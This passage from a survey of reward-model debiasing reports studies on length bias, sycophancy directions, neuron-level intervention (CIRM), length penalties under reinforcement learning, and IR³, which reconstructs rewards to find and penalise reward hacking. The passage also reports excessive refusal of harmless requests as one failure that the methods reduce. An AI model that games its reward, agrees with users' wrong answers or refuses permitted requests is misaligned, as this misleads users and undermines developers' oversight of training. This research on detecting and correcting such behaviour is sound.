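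The strength of the edit matters when the direction also carries useful information. In another test, the answers ended with a confidence rating of low, medium or high, and Fein and colleagues measured how well each model's preferred rating correlated with its correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1. For AllenAI's model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1. A developer would need labelled examples to choose α.

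### Effects on benchmarks and best-of-64

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit does no significant harm, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of more than 5 points. A 5-point loss would be about as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's public ranking.

They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems. The average size of the correlation between length and reward within each problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounted for nearly all of both changes. Its correlation fell from 0.297 to 0.005, and its accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models had almost no correlation to remove, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Length calibration lowered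 average accuracy to 61.2%, mainly because AllenAI's model lost 3.6 points.

On AlpacaEval, judges compared the edited models' selections with those of the original models. The edited versions of four models had length-controlled win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%, but AllenAI's won only 46.2%. Fein and colleagues built a new direction for this test from the longest and shortest answers to other AlpacaEval prompts, rather than reusing the one from mathematics. A correction fitted to one kind of prompt may be wrong for another, because a model can favour shorter answers on one task and longer answers on another. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, penalised wordy mathematics solutions but tended to score longer AlpacaEval answers higher.

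### Why agreement with the user resisted removal

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is …". They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, so that agreeing with a wrong user could not count as reasonable deference. Every model still favored the user's wrong answer in at least 23.7% of cases, and the rate reached 58.3% for AllenAI's model and 63.3% for DeBERTa.

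They built a direction from answers that agreed with the suggestion and answers that didn't. Removing it reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement. The table gives averages over four datasets for two of the models. Its last column covers questions that the reward model got wrong without help.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
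| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |

The activations explain part of this. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them to distinguish agreement with a user who was right from agreement with one who was wrong. These classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Similar classifiers for wordy and concise answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, but their scores usually fell close to chance after a single direction was removed from the activations.

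Agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims look very similar in the reward model's final layer, so removing a direction for agreement lowers the reward for both. The harmful behaviour is agreeing with a false claim, and a linear edit could target it only if the reward model represented that combination of agreement and falsehood along a separate direction.

An earlier attempt, described in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), looked more successful. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted a multiple of the classifier's output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked or disliked each one. As N rose to 32, best-of-N sampling with the original reward made the feedback depend more on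 the user's opinion, while the corrected reward made it depend less. However, feedback on a poem has no single correct answer, and the experiment did not measure whether the penalty also discouraged agreement with users who were right.

### Holding individual neurons at fixed values

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons throughout the reward model instead of one direction at the end. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with it, positively or negatively, across 500 RewardBench examples. When scoring a new response, it sets those neurons to their median values.

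The idea comes from causal analysis. A response affects its score partly through these neurons and partly by other routes. If the neurons are held at the same values for two responses, any remaining difference in score comes from the other routes. This difference is called the controlled direct effect. But CIRM selects neurons by correlation, so it could select a neuron that responds to thorough explanations because thorough explanations are long. Like the causal training methods, CIRM is therefore not guaranteed to separate quality from the features that correlate with it, despite its name.

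Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench into pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A bias toward longer answers helps a reward model on the first group. They tested CIRM against a fixed length penalty and length calibration on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

| Correction | FsfairX, longer preferred | FsfairX, shorter preferred | GRM, longer preferred | GRM, shorter preferred |
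|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| Length calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 90.2% | 89.4% |

The CIRM paper emphasises that CIRM avoids a trade-off, since it raises accuracy on both kinds of pair. With FsfairX, it does so by changing very little. Both gains are about 0.1 points, and the edit covers fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Calibration lowers FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points on one kind of pair and raises it by 8 on the other, which most developers would accept. CIRM also lowered both models' accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer had fewer paragraphs.

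Calibration looks worse on RM-Bench, a test that varies how stylish the right and wrong answers are. It raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the wrong answer was more stylish, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the right answer was. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Calibration replaced a bias towards style with a bias against it, while CIRM left most of the original bias in place.

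### Training policies on corrected rewards

Fein and colleagues and Papadatos and Freedman tested their corrected reward models only with best-of-N, without training a policy on them. The studies of calibration and CIRM used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on those pairs with DPO. This is fairly mild optimisation, as in the RRM experiments.

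Huang and colleagues found that calibration raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and 7 for a Gemma policy, compared with the original reward. Shinoda and colleagues repeated the comparison with CIRM. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Reward model and correction | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length in characters |
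|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |
| GRM, none | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM, length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM, length calibration | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| GRM, CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

CIRM had the highest uncorrected win rates, and the length penalty had the highest length-controlled win rates, so the ranking depends on how much one corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. CIRM's gain with FsfairX is hard to attribute to a weaker length bias, because the longer response was preferred in 63% of the training pairs both with and without the edit.

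#### A length penalty under reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues most directly tested whether a simple correction still works during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. However, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed noticeably in the runs without a penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady in all runs, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the damage.

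A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, which are normally distributed with variance 1 in the reference policy's responses. Training with a KL penalty of weight λ and then removing length from the reward changes the policy's average quality by

−ρ/λ,

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in those responses. If ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, quality falls by half a point. If ρ = −0.5, it rises by half a point. Confidence changes according to its own correlation with length, so if the longer answers are the ones that hedge, confidence rises. A benchmark of fixed responses can't predict these changes, because the correlations depend on the policy that the developer is about to train. Lamparth and colleagues use a version of this case to prove that the same correction, with identical benchmark results, can help with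 one reference policy and do harm with another.

#### Working back from a policy that has already learned to cheat

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward a policy was trained on without access to its reward model. If the policy is close to the exponential tilt, they can infer what training rewarded from which responses it made more likely. They train a network to distinguish one response by the trained policy from four by the reference policy, and use the network's scores as the reconstructed reward. In tests where they knew the original reward, its rank correlation with the reconstructed one was between 0.81 and 0.89.

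Next, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They flag any feature whose contribution on a small set of known exploits is at least two standard deviations above its usual value. For a policy with a length bias, they flagged 22 features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding.

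They then trained the policy further in four ways. Three used PPO and either left the flagged features out of the reward, subtracted them as a penalty, or capped their average contribution. The fourth sampled several responses per prompt and trained the policy to imitate the best one under the penalised reward. The table compares these with other remedies in two experiments, one on a synthetic proxy reward and one on excessive refusals.

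| Method | Proxy minus gold reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original proxy | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features left out | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitation of the best sample | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

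With the penalty, the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38 and the proxy reward fell from about 5.4 to 4.8, so the gap between them shrank both because responses improved and because scores were less inflated. These tests are stronger than those using selection or DPO, because the policy could search for new exploits during training.

IR³ had an advantage in this comparison because it used roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the same exploits that the experiments measured, while a general KL penalty uses no such information. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing these examples limits the method to kinds of reward hacking that someone already recognises, and that the method repairs a policy only after the flawed training. The reconstructed reward is also a new proxy with its own errors, which a policy could exploit with longer training.
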